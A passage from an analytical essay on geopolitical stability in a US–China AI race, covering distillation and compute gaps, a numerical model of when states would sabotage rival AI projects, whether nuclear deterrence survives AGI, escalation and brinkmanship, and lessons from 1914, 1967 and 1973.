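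None of these channels supplies computing power. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent. This gap would matter most in an intelligence recursion. If the leader had 100,000 artificial researchers, as in Hendrycks's illustration, a follower that stole the model but had a sixteenth of the computing power could run only about 6,000.

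Distillation also stops working when the leader keeps its best model for internal use. ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies held models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to learn from. In the earlier table of project stages, a strike averted the largest loss during internal use, so diffusion is likely to be weakest at the stage when a rival has the most reason to strike.

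Still, a follower that depends on the leader's models has some reason to leave the leader's project alone, because wrecking it would interrupt the follower's own progress. That adds to *a*, though probably not much for a government that expects the project to end its independence.

### From a better model to a stronger country

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives historical reasons to expect the winner to exploit its lead slowly. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains power from general-purpose technologies such as electricity by spreading them through its whole economy, whether or not it invented them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across many industries. Ding attributes this largely to the number of ordinary engineers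 the United States trained. Japan later led in parts of the electronics industry but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

New technologies can take decades to be widely adopted. The economic historian Paul David found that in 1899, almost 20 years after the first central power stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. It took about another 20 years for that share to reach half, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit. If an AI lead took ten years to produce economic dominance and followers caught up in seven months, the leader would be ahead for about 6 per cent of the time it needed.

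AI may spread faster than electricity did. El Financiero reports that Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, moved most of its work to a Chinese model and cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000. But Polsia was already built around AI and only had to change supplier, while a hospital or shipyard would have to reorganise its work to adopt AI.

Military advantage might not need such wide adoption. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring military advantages but thinks they are easy to overstate and that moving first gains less than people assume. This view fits missile defence, which a state would have to build and deploy, better than it fits a cyberattack on a rival's command network, which a few people with the right model might be able to carry out.

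A short lead in AI can produce a long lead in weapons research. OpenAI researchers imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. At that rate, a seven-month lead would yield almost six years of ordinary progress, which would seriously worry a country that relies on hidden submarines. The leader would still have to turn the research into working sensors and deploy them across an ocean.

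*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that slow adoption is reassuring. In this RAND model of two competing economies, wide use of AI produces experience, which improves the technology, and profits, which pay for more computers. These effects can widen the leader's lead even without AI that improves itself. In simulations over a wide range of assumptions, the lead either kept growing or shrank because of imitation and the difficulty of investing quickly.

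A small difference in the rate of imitation can decide whether a lead shrinks or grows. In a simplified example, reinvestment adds 30 per cent to a lead each year and imitation removes 40 per cent, so a lead of 10 shrinks by a net 10 per cent a year, to about 6 after five years. If imitation removes only 20 per cent a year, the lead grows to about 16 over the same period.

Sytsma also finds that a follower's countermeasures work best while the gap is small. The study concerns economic policy, but a government could draw the same conclusion about sabotage and act early, while the lead still looks harmless. Sytsma assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can control it, so the model does not show how likely such a runaway lead is.

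### Close races and fast growth

A small gap can make governments hurry. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". In the Oxford race model described earlier, the leader also takes less care when its lead is smaller.

The RAND race model helps separate the effects of a close contest from those of rapid diffusion. In the earlier example, accelerating alone gained a country 20, which outweighed the expected loss of 10 from the added danger. If first place were still worth 100 but quick imitation raised the value of second place from 20 to 70, accelerating would gain only 7.5, so both countries could hold back. In a lopsided race with slow imitation, accelerating might improve the odds of winning by only five percentage points, a gain of 4.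 The incentive to accelerate is therefore strongest when the rivals are close and the loser cannot catch up afterwards. Today's short lags show that the race is fairly close, but they are weaker evidence about whether the loser could catch up after a breakthrough.

If AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of the same number of months can mean a much larger gap in capability. The table shows how many times more capable the leader would be on a measure that doubles at a steady rate. The 13-month lead is roughly what ChinaTalk expects if China could no longer learn from American models.

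| Lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 11 times | 128 times |
| 13 months | 9.5 times | 91 times | About 8,000 times |

These numbers are illustrative, and they measure capability rather than power. An AI that can complete tasks 16 times as long does not give its owner 16 times as many missiles, and the two sides might still be equally able to protect their networks.

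The table's figures also hold only if both sides speed up together. If only the leader does, its lead grows in months as well as in capability. For example, a leader might be four months ahead while both sides double their capability every four months. If the leader then starts doubling every month, four months later it is 16 times as capable as the follower, which would need 16 months at its old pace to reach that level. Stealing the leader's model could let the follower accelerate too, but with fewer chips.

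### When the leader defends its lead

Rapid diffusion may reassure the follower but alarm the leader. Burdette and Demelash find that states are more likely to attack to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. This finding applies when diffusion is rapid, because a monopolist that expects rivals to catch up within months has little time to stop them.

A leader can also restrict a follower's access to chips and models. Washington limits sales of advanced chips and has tightened the rules on renting them, and American companies are blocking distillation. These measures are far less dangerous than bombing, but they can raise a follower's estimate of both *q* and *w*. In the example at the start of this section, restrictions that doubled *w* from 40 to 80 would raise the loss averted by an attack from 24 to 43.2, just enough to justify an open attack.

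Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that a commanding American lead could make China think it has little time left to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Restrictions could also make China give up the race. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that China's choice will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing and how hard it thinks catching up would be. A government might accept second place if it considers AGI distant, but it would have more reason to consider sabotage if it considers AGI both near and decisive.

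American leaders want a larger lead partly so that they have time to be careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Without one, leaders can justify postponing caution indefinitely by saying they need to get ahead first.

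ChinaTalk argues that the United States would give up less by slowing down than Amodei suggests, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. It predicts that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead without eliminating it, while delayed releases would leave the real gap about the same or even widen it. If American officials accepted this, they would have less reason to race. Chinese officials might still find the delays alarming, because a company that holds back a model for safety tests looks much like one that is using it in secret.

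### More than two contenders

When several companies are serious contenders, an attack on one may mainly help the others. The United States already has several such companies. Tom's Hardware places models from OpenAI, Google and Meta between Anthropic's leading model and the best Chinese one. Suppose China believes the leading American company has a 40 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage and two others have 10 per cent each. If China destroys the leader's project and the other two companies' chances each rise to 20 per cent, the total danger falls only from 60 per cent to 40. With *w* at 100, the strike averts a loss of 20, too little to justify an open attack. Washington could also move the attacked company's staff to the other two. To remove the danger, China would have to attack all three, which would look much more like a war on the United States.

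This restraint is weaker among states. Segal counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe, and describes the AI world as bipolar. Middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to gain by adopting AI widely, but none seems close enough to take the lead if China or the United States lost its best project.

If a third state did come close, the value of a strike would depend on that state's relationship with the attacker. A successful strike might cut a rival's chance of a decisive advantage from 50 per cent to 10 per cent and raise the third state's from 10 per cent to 30 per cent. If the attacker would suffer a loss of 100 from either state's success, the strike would reduce its expected loss by 20. If the third state were an ally whose success would mean a loss of only 20, the reduction would be 36. Allies that share technology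 could therefore make an attack on their common rival more attractive.

A third state can also make each government wait for another to act. If China and Russia both feared an American project, each would benefit from the other's attack without bearing the cost. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. In the base example, where an attack costs 40 and averts 52.8, a single threatened state always attacks. If two identical states decide separately, in one equilibrium each attacks with a probability of about 24 per cent, and the chance that at least one attacks is about 43 per cent. In another equilibrium, one state always attacks and the other never does, which might happen if Russia had much less to lose than China.

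The spread of AI also increases the number of possible saboteurs. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A guarded AI laboratory is a much harder target than an unpatched browser. But as such tools improve, an American company that is hacked will have more suspects, and Washington might blame Beijing for an attack that came from somewhere else.

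## Nuclear escalation when a rival nears decisive advantage

The two governments most likely to sabotage each other's AI projects both have nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman worried that a state falling behind might even use small nuclear weapons to stop the leading state. The argument for expecting this starts with a government that believes a rival's AI will soon take away its nuclear deterrent or its independence. It tries hacking, sabotage or conventional attack, but these fail or look too slow. It then threatens to use nuclear weapons, or uses them, while they are still effective. A limited attack on a datacentre could also escalate to nuclear war even though neither side wanted one.

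### What China would expect

In the review for IAPS, Delaney asks whether China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. His reasons on each side are more useful than his estimate of 70 per cent.

If an intelligence recursion widened the American lead, the United States could obstruct its rivals' projects while it built economic and eventually military dominance. Delaney doubts that American companies can keep Chinese spies out, so China would probably anticipate much of this. China would also have little reason to trust American assurances, because of the commitment problem and because the United States has sometimes pursued regime change abroad.

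However, influential people in China seem more doubtful than those in the United States that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Spies who learn what a laboratory has built still cannot tell how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power. China might also be confident that it can catch up. Mueller suggests in the Perry World House collection that China could be content to let the United States reach AGI first because it expects to use the technology better, and that it might doubt the US government could control a system built by a private company.

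Scepticism about superintelligence may only delay a government's fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. If the government changed its mind after years of scepticism, it would have less time to try anything short of force.

Delaney also points out that a dominant United States might still leave China alone. The United States could be able to win any confrontation and still be harmed by it. A confrontation would disrupt trade and divert resources from a booming economy, and if some Chinese missiles still worked, it would put American cities at risk. American restraint would therefore depend heavily on whether those missiles still worked.

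### Whether the deterrent would survive

In the same collection, Fearon makes the fullest case that nuclear weapons would still deter a state with AGI. A state can escape nuclear retaliation only by disabling all of the enemy's weapons first or by intercepting nearly everything the enemy launches. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible.

Some of his reasons apply to any intelligence, however great. AGI cannot break the laws of physics. If a general picks a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, AGI cannot know the result until the order goes out. It also cannot predict exactly how a war will unfold, because the outcome depends on more interactions than anyone could measure. AGI could improve the simulations that planners use, but a disarming strike would happen only once, and nobody could practise it on the real forces, so planners would have no data to show whether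 the simulations were right.

The more launchers an enemy has, the harder it is to destroy them all. Suppose an enemy has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.995 per cent against each launcher.

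Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, went through the problem piece by piece in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025:

| Attacker's task | How AI might help | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Combine sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes | Jam sensors; play recorded submarine noise as a decoy |
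| Find missiles carried on trucks | Search satellite images and intercepted signals faster | Use netting, tunnels and dummy launchers; drive faster |
| Disable command systems | Hack warning networks or block launch orders | Keep separate networks and very deep bunkers; prepare orders in advance |
| Intercept surviving missiles | Predict flight paths; tell warheads from decoys | Add cheap decoys; use missiles that manoeuvre |

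Most of these countermeasures do not require the defender to have equally good AI, and the attacker has to succeed at several tasks at once. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could ruin the attacker's plan. Cutting off the defender's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

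Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, is more confident still. Fearon reports his argument that combining data from many sensors to locate every weapon may be a problem that no computer, even a quantum one, could solve in practice. Winter-Levy is unsure about going that far. Geist also argues that AI can help the side that is hiding, which does not depend on such a strong claim. In a review of Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would mix AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead an attacker.

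A near-perfect missile defence would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made the oceans transparent, states could move their submarines into large lakes.

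Fearon's best example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population, 2 per cent of China's, and a tiny economy compared with either. Before nuclear weapons, a country like this would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now nobody can safely invade North Korea, and the United States, despite its wealth and thousands of warheads, has not made it give up its weapons programme. If an economic advantage this large gives so little control, even explosive growth from AGI might not let the United States dictate to China.

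The example covers only invasion and coercion. A government might also fear losing its independence in other ways, such as through AI propaganda that turned its own people against it. Fearon expects such propaganda to produce more distrust and division, not obedience to a foreign power, but he concedes that there would be no obvious defence if AGI really could control minds. Missiles would be a poor response to slow subversion, because no single act would clearly justify firing them.

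### Where the deterrent could weaken

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues instead that a large AI lead could undermine mutual assured destruction. A successful first strike could start and finish a great-power war within hours.

A partial advantage has some precedent. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. This tracking never came close to making a disarming strike possible, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can respond, which would be more likely in a fast takeoff.

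Rivals would have years of warning if a state covered the seabed with sensors or built a vast missile shield, but they might have none if it used AI to extract more information from satellite images it already had. The least visible improvements could therefore be the most dangerous, and a government that knew this might fear a breakthrough even when it saw no sign of one.

Strategists also disagree about how complete a first strike would have to be. On one view, destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons is pointless because the other 10 per cent would still be devastating. American policymakers have long held instead that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that the ability to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. If AI cut the number of Chinese weapons likely to survive a first strike from 100 to ten, supporters of the first view would say little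 had changed, but Chinese planners who expected Washington to act on the second would be alarmed.

Fearon doubts that better odds of success would lead anyone to plan a first strike outside a crisis. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other may be tempted to strike first. Schelling's burglar problem would then return, with each side's nuclear forces as the target.

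### When leaders cannot check

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that either deterrence survives AGI and the winner of the race will not rule the world, or AGI threatens deterrence and states will take serious risks to preserve it.

In the strike condition, a secure deterrent lowers *w*, the loss if the rival succeeds. In the earlier example, the rival has a 60 per cent chance of a decisive advantage and a strike averts a loss of 52.8. If surviving nuclear forces reduced *w* from 100 to 30, the strike would avert only 19.2. That is less than the state would lose by attacking openly (40) or by sabotage (20), so neither would be justified. A state that kept its deterrent would also have less reason to hurry, because it could still use it to resist demands after the rival had AGI.

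But leaders act on their own estimate of *w*. Suppose they think there is a 70 per cent chance that Fearon is right and *w* is 30, and a 30 per cent chance that he is wrong and *w* is 100. Their average estimate of *w* is then 51, and a strike would avert a loss of about 29, so they would choose sabotage but not bombing.

Fearon's point about testing applies to defenders too. An attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike, which should make it hesitate, but this also means the defender cannot be sure the strike would fail. A cautious government might therefore assume that its own disarming strike would fail and that its enemy's would succeed.

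Mueller accepts that desperate states sometimes start disastrous wars, as Japan did in 1941, and thinks Chinese leaders who faced a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly desperate. Winter-Levy suggests that leaders might hold back because they know what a nuclear war would look like, whereas life after losing an AI race is hard to picture and might turn out to be tolerable.

### Running out of lesser options

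Even a frightened government would probably start with something other than nuclear weapons. Delaney lists the possible attacks in order of severity:

1. hacking training runs and datacentres
2. deniable sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut cables
3. frequent assassinations of leading researchers
4. conventional missile strikes on datacentres and the power grid
5. small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
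6. nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across a continent

He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. China would start near the top of the list and move down it gradually, which would show Washington how serious China was and leave time to negotiate.

The lesser attacks might fail if the United States moved its projects underground or spread training across many sites. Delaney thinks an electromagnetic pulse could still delay American AI by years, which gives a desperate government a reason to consider using one.

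Trying each option in turn takes time. If a government needed a month to try each one and judge the result, it would reach nuclear weapons after four months. If the rival's advantage became irreversible two months after the danger was clear, the government would have time only for hacking and deniable sabotage. It would then have to accept defeat or skip several steps. A fast takeoff could therefore leave too little time for the gradual escalation that supporters of MAIM rely on.

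China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The promise makes a nuclear threat over AI less likely and, if Beijing did make one, less believable. But it is only a statement of policy, and a government that expected to lose its independence might abandon it.

Using nuclear weapons would rarely make sense for China, because the United States could retaliate. If nuclear war would be a loss of 200 for China, a strike would be worthwhile only if China valued the loss from American success at more than about 194, even if the American project was certain to succeed and a strike was certain to end it. Its leaders would have to think that being dominated was almost as bad as being destroyed. Threatening a strike is different, because the government making the threat hopes never to carry it out.

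### Brinkmanship

Schelling explained how brinkmanship, a contest in taking risks, lets a government threaten a war that it would never deliberately start. The government takes steps that might get out of hand, such as moving missiles or raising the alert level, and leaves the rival to decide how much danger it can stand. He compared the two sides to climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither would jump, but either can frighten the other by moving to where the ground is slippery.

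Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match and conflict after them to an auction. In a wrestling match, the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. In the nuclear auction, the sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons, so the side that cares more has an advantage.

The country that is behind in AI may have more at stake than the leader. Suppose each country would lose 200 in a nuclear war. If the leader finishes its project without a war, it gains 20 and the follower loses 100. The leader does better to stop if continuing carries more than about a 9 per cent risk of war. The follower would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent if that made the leader stop.

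The follower's advantage disappears if the leader expects to be overtaken. If stopping would let the follower finish first, and the leader would lose 100 as a result, the leader would keep going at any risk below about 55 per cent. Both countries would then accept very high risks, and each would see its own position as defensive. If the follower offered to stop as well, the leader's limit would fall back to 9 per cent, so the terms of the demand may matter as much as the threat behind it.

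Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into formal models in a 1988 article on brinkmanship and his 1990 book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*. If each side knew exactly how much risk the other would accept, the less determined one would give way at once and there would be no dangerous crisis. Crises arise because neither side is sure, and each can hope that the other will give way first. The more determined side does not always win. If each step adds a 2 per cent risk of war and the follower needs five steps to convince the leader that it is serious, the total risk of war is almost 10 per cent.

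Brinkmanship over AI would be difficult because the follower needs to make the leader stop. Schelling distinguished this from deterring someone from starting, which is usually easier. The leader can keep its computers running throughout the crisis, and each week of talks brings the project closer to completion, so the follower has a reason to raise the risk quickly. The leader might also announce a halt and continue in secret. America's failure to make North Korea abandon its weapons programme suggests that such demands are hard to enforce, even with overwhelming nuclear superiority.

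### From a datacentre to a nuclear crisis

Delaney warns that a government may see the bombing of one of its datacentres as worse than a limited attack, even if the attacker expects otherwise, because AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military strength. If China attacked with an intercontinental missile, American officers who saw it approaching could not safely assume that it carried ordinary explosives, because China designed these missiles to carry nuclear warheads.

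A leading state whose AI project is attacked might retaliate by destroying one of the attacker's datacentres. Mueller notes that this may not deter a state that is losing the race, which could be happy to lose its own project if the leader lost a better one. The leader would then have to threaten greater harm than it had suffered. It might choose power stations or military bases as targets, and the exchange would no longer be limited to AI projects.

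A cyberattack could escalate through a misunderstanding. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and communications centres. Winter-Levy says that anything resembling a cyberattack on such a system could start a spiral of escalation. Hackers who cut the power to a datacentre might also black out a nearby radar station, and officers there would know only that their warning system had failed during a crisis. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a trend towards building AI into nuclear command. If governments do this, such confusion will become more likely, because a datacentre might then serve both a rival's AI research and its nuclear forces.

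According to *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a press summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis, states that think AI could disable their command systems may reduce the number of steps needed to launch a counterattack, and might also let junior commanders decide whether to launch. Both changes make it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but they also increase the risk of a launch by mistake. For example, if each independent check catches 90 per cent of false alarms, three checks let through one false alarm in 1,000, while a single check lets through one in ten.

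Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear states seem less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are confident that their forces could survive an attack, which implies that the risk is greatest among the states with the least confidence. Nuclear states broadly accept that a human should stay involved in launch decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they have not agreed on what this means and have no way to enforce it.

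Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident and that leaders usually avoid knowingly taking large risks. That is a good reason to doubt that one blackout would lead straight to a launch. But leaders have usually had days or weeks to find out what happened. During the false alarm of 1979, officers could check working satellites and radars. They would have had much less information if an attack had disabled those systems.

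### What a nuclear reply adds to the cost of striking

In the strike condition, *e*(*pb* + *qw*) > *a*, a certain nuclear reply would raise *a* to 200, which is more than the left side can reach. With *b* at 60 and *w* at 100, the averted loss would be only 160 even if the rival were certain to attack and to gain a decisive advantage, and even if a strike would remove the whole danger.

A nuclear reply can deter an attack without being certain. If an open attack otherwise brings the attacker a loss of 40, each percentage point of risk of a nuclear reply adds 1.6. In the example where the attack averts a loss of 52.8, a risk above 8 per cent is enough to prevent it. An untraceable hack that brings a loss of 5 is harder to deter and would require a risk of about 25 per cent. These thresholds also depend on how much the attacker fears losing the race. If it counted defeat as a loss of 200 instead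 of 100, it would still attack openly unless the risk exceeded 38 per cent.

The dispute is about whether an attacker would believe even the lowest of these figures, because a nuclear reply would put the victim's own cities at risk. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons are so destructive that attackers would take even a small chance of a nuclear reply seriously, which should discourage large-scale attacks on either country's AI industry. He still doubts that limited or deniable attacks can be deterred, and nobody knows in advance how large an attack would have to be to bring a nuclear reply.

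Governments can try to make the threat more believable by making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break, or by placing datacentres near cities so that an attack would kill more people and seem harder to ignore. But if a government sets a precise red line, the attacker knows how far it can safely go, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats. Placing datacentres near cities would endanger the people it was supposed to help protect.

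The risk of nuclear escalation that restrains an attacker may come less from deliberate retaliation than from the confusion after an attack. Better communications and more careful launch procedures would then make any one attack less dangerous, but could also make a government more willing to attack. If they cut the risk of escalation from 10 per cent to 5, the expected loss from the open attack in the example would fall from 56 to 48. The attack would avert a loss of 52.8 either way, so the government would now go ahead. Cold War strategists called this the stability-instability paradox: when the nuclear balance seems safer, fighting below the nuclear level may seem safer too.

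## What 1914, 1967 and 1973 show

Long before nuclear weapons existed, governments had to choose between striking first and waiting. In the summer of 1914, several European governments believed that a few days' delay in mobilizing could lose them a war. Israel struck first in June 1967 but waited in October 1973, although its leaders learned on the morning of the war that Egypt and Syria were about to attack.

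### From Sarajevo to Liège

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and sent it an ultimatum on 23 July. Germany supported Austria-Hungary, Russia supported Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. The continental powers could not fight at full strength without mobilising, which meant calling up reservists, equipping them and moving them to the frontier by rail. Mobilising took about two weeks and multiplied the size of an army.

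| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 24–25 July | Russia resolves to support Serbia even if it means war, and begins secret preparations |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia mobilises against Austria-Hungary only |
| 30 July, 3 am | The German chancellor presses Austria-Hungary to negotiate |
| 30 July, 6 pm | Russia orders general mobilisation |
| 31 July | Germany confirms the news at 11:45 am and begins preliminary mobilisation at 1 pm |
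| 1 August | France and Germany mobilise; Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3–4 August | Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium |

The leaders knew these steps were dangerous, as Herwig (2011) stresses in *Military Doomsday Machine*, but many thought going second was more dangerous. Van Evera (1984) collected their estimates in *The Cult of the Offensive*. General Joffre warned the French cabinet that France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. A Russian general feared losing the war before Russia could start fighting. But the Prussian war minister thought Germany could start two or three days after Russia because its army mobilised faster.

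Germany's war plan allowed six weeks to defeat France before the army turned east, as Sass (2014) explains in *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, and assumed that Russia would be slow to prepare. Each day of Russian preparation therefore used up part of the six weeks. The German army also had to capture the Belgian railway junction at Liège, with its bridges and tunnels intact, before the Belgians could organise a defence. The plan required Germany to attack almost as soon as it mobilised, whereas Russia could mobilise and wait at the frontier.

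A head start is only useful if the other side doesn't notice it immediately. In 1912 Austria-Hungary mobilised near the Russian border without Russian intelligence finding out. In 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently hoped to hide Russia's mobilisation from Germany in the same way, until the German ambassador walked into his ministry with one of the red posters announcing it. Van Evera calculates that governments detected most major secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within a day or two. By going first, a government could gain at most about two to four days.

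In his account, the temptation to go first depends on how secretly a state can prepare, how far its preparations would shift the balance of forces, and how much territory that shift would let it take or hold. He judges that the war was only modestly preemptive. Germany's motive was largely preventive. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of its general staff, told the foreign minister in May 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and that he saw no alternative to fighting while Germany could still win.

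### Whether timetables caused the war

Military technology in 1914 favoured defenders. Machine guns and barbed wire made attacks extremely costly, and railways let defenders bring up reinforcements. *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (Snyder, 1984) argues that this should have made Europe very stable. A country that mobilised two days late would have lost little, because its enemy could not have advanced far.

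Military doctrine can destabilise a crisis even when the weapons do not. Van Evera blames the outbreak of war in 1914 on a widespread and mistaken belief in the advantages of attack, which he calls the "cult of the offensive". This belief made short delays look fatal and made Russia's growing army look like a threat to Germany's existence. Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1989) traces it partly to the needs of armies as organisations and to planners who oversimplified their task.

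The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that leaders lost control of events because of their generals' timetables. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), he points out that Russia's ministers chose a risky course on 24 and 25 July, and that they would not have tried to hide their preparations if they had thought them harmless. He accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short negotiations that might have succeeded. But he thinks governments had begun to negotiate seriously only because military measures had made war likely.

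The German chancellor's change of mind on the night of 29 July is an important test of these accounts. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had encouraged Austria-Hungary for weeks, but at 3 am he demanded that it accept a negotiated solution. Trachtenberg thinks the news of Russia's partial mobilisation had convinced him that Russia was not bluffing. Van Evera thinks he was reacting to signs that Britain would not stay neutral. He had heard both within hours of each other. If Trachtenberg is right, Russia's partial mobilisation led Germany to seek a negotiated solution, and its general mobilisation the next day left no time to reach one.

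Zagare, in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, supports Trachtenberg with a game-theoretic model in which Austria-Hungary and Germany went ahead because they expected Russia to stand aside. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker reply that Trachtenberg makes the two sides look too similar. Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement because Russia would soon be too strong, whereas France and Russia mobilised because they thought war was only days away. Schuker adds that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn on them.

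These explanations suggest different dangers in an AI crisis. If Van Evera and Snyder are right, a government might strike because it overrates sabotage, perhaps on the advice of a cyber command whose budget depends on that belief. If Trachtenberg is right, a government might put its hackers on alert to force its rival into talks, and instead convince the rival that there is no time to talk. Copeland's explanation is the closest to MAIM, because in it the main motive is a forecast of the rival's future power, and slower timetables would not have removed that motive in 1914.

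### The Israeli strike of June 1967

In mid-May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel was massing troops against Syria. On 14 May Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, began moving his army into the Sinai desert, which borders Israel. Two days later Egypt asked the United Nations to withdraw its peacekeepers from the border. On the night of 22 May Nasser announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. The straits were the sea route to Israel's southern port, and Israel had said for ten years that it would treat a closure as an act of war.

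Israel responded by calling up its reservists, who made up most of its army. Their absence left farms, factories and bus depots short of workers, and the economy slowed. Egypt could keep its standing army in the desert for months, but Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised for nearly as long. Waiting therefore harmed Israel even if Egypt never attacked, and the strike condition does not include this harm. If Israel lost 2 for each week it stayed mobilised and its government expected the standoff to last ten weeks, attacking would avert a further loss of 20.

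Israel still waited two weeks after the straits closed. On 26 May President Johnson told its foreign minister that Israel would not be alone unless it decided to act alone. American officials were confident that Israel would win no matter who started the war. The Central Intelligence Agency estimated that Israel could control the air over Sinai within 24 hours if it attacked first, and within two or three days if Egypt did. On 30 May Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt, and on 4 June the Israeli cabinet decided to go to war.

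The next morning Israel sent almost its whole air force against Egypt's airfields, keeping only about a dozen fighters for home defence. It destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft, most on the ground. By evening Israel had destroyed roughly 400 Arab aircraft and lost 19 of its own. On the American estimate, surprise let Israel win faster and with fewer Israeli losses, but did not decide who would win.

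Nasser had chosen to let Israel strike first. He called off an attack that his military chief had planned for late May. He later said he had warned his commanders on 2 June that Israel would attack within days. He feared losing international support if Egypt fired the first shot, and he underestimated how much damage his air force would suffer if he waited.

The Israeli attack was only partly preemptive, although it is the usual example of preemption. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff at the time, said in 1968 that he did not believe Nasser had wanted war, and that the two divisions sent into Sinai on 14 May were too few for an offensive. Menachem Begin, a cabinet minister in 1967, later said that the Egyptian deployments did not prove that Nasser was about to attack. Israel also had a preventive motive, because the Arab armies were becoming better prepared and coordinated while its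 own economy suffered. Israeli generals also argued that if Israel accepted the closure of the straits, its neighbours would stop believing its threats.

This desire to restore deterrence, together with the strain of waiting, explains Israel's decision to fight better than a belief that Egypt would attack that week. Fear of an Egyptian air attack helps explain why Israel began with the airfields. A government that announced a red line for AI could face the same problem. If a rival crossed the line, the government might sabotage the rival's project even if it did not think the project especially dangerous, because doing nothing would weaken its later threats.

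### Waiting in October 1973

After 1967 Israel held Sinai and the Golan Heights, and Egypt and Syria wanted them back. In April and May 1973 Israel received warnings that they would attack. Military intelligence thought this unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, brought forward the formation of new units, moved equipment closer to the fronts and strengthened the borders. Accounts differ on how many reservists he called up, but the alert cost tens of millions of Israeli pounds. No attack came. The alert might have deterred one, or Egypt might never have intended to attack that spring. Either way, military intelligence appeared to have been right, which made it harder for Elazar to justify another expensive mobilisation in the autumn.

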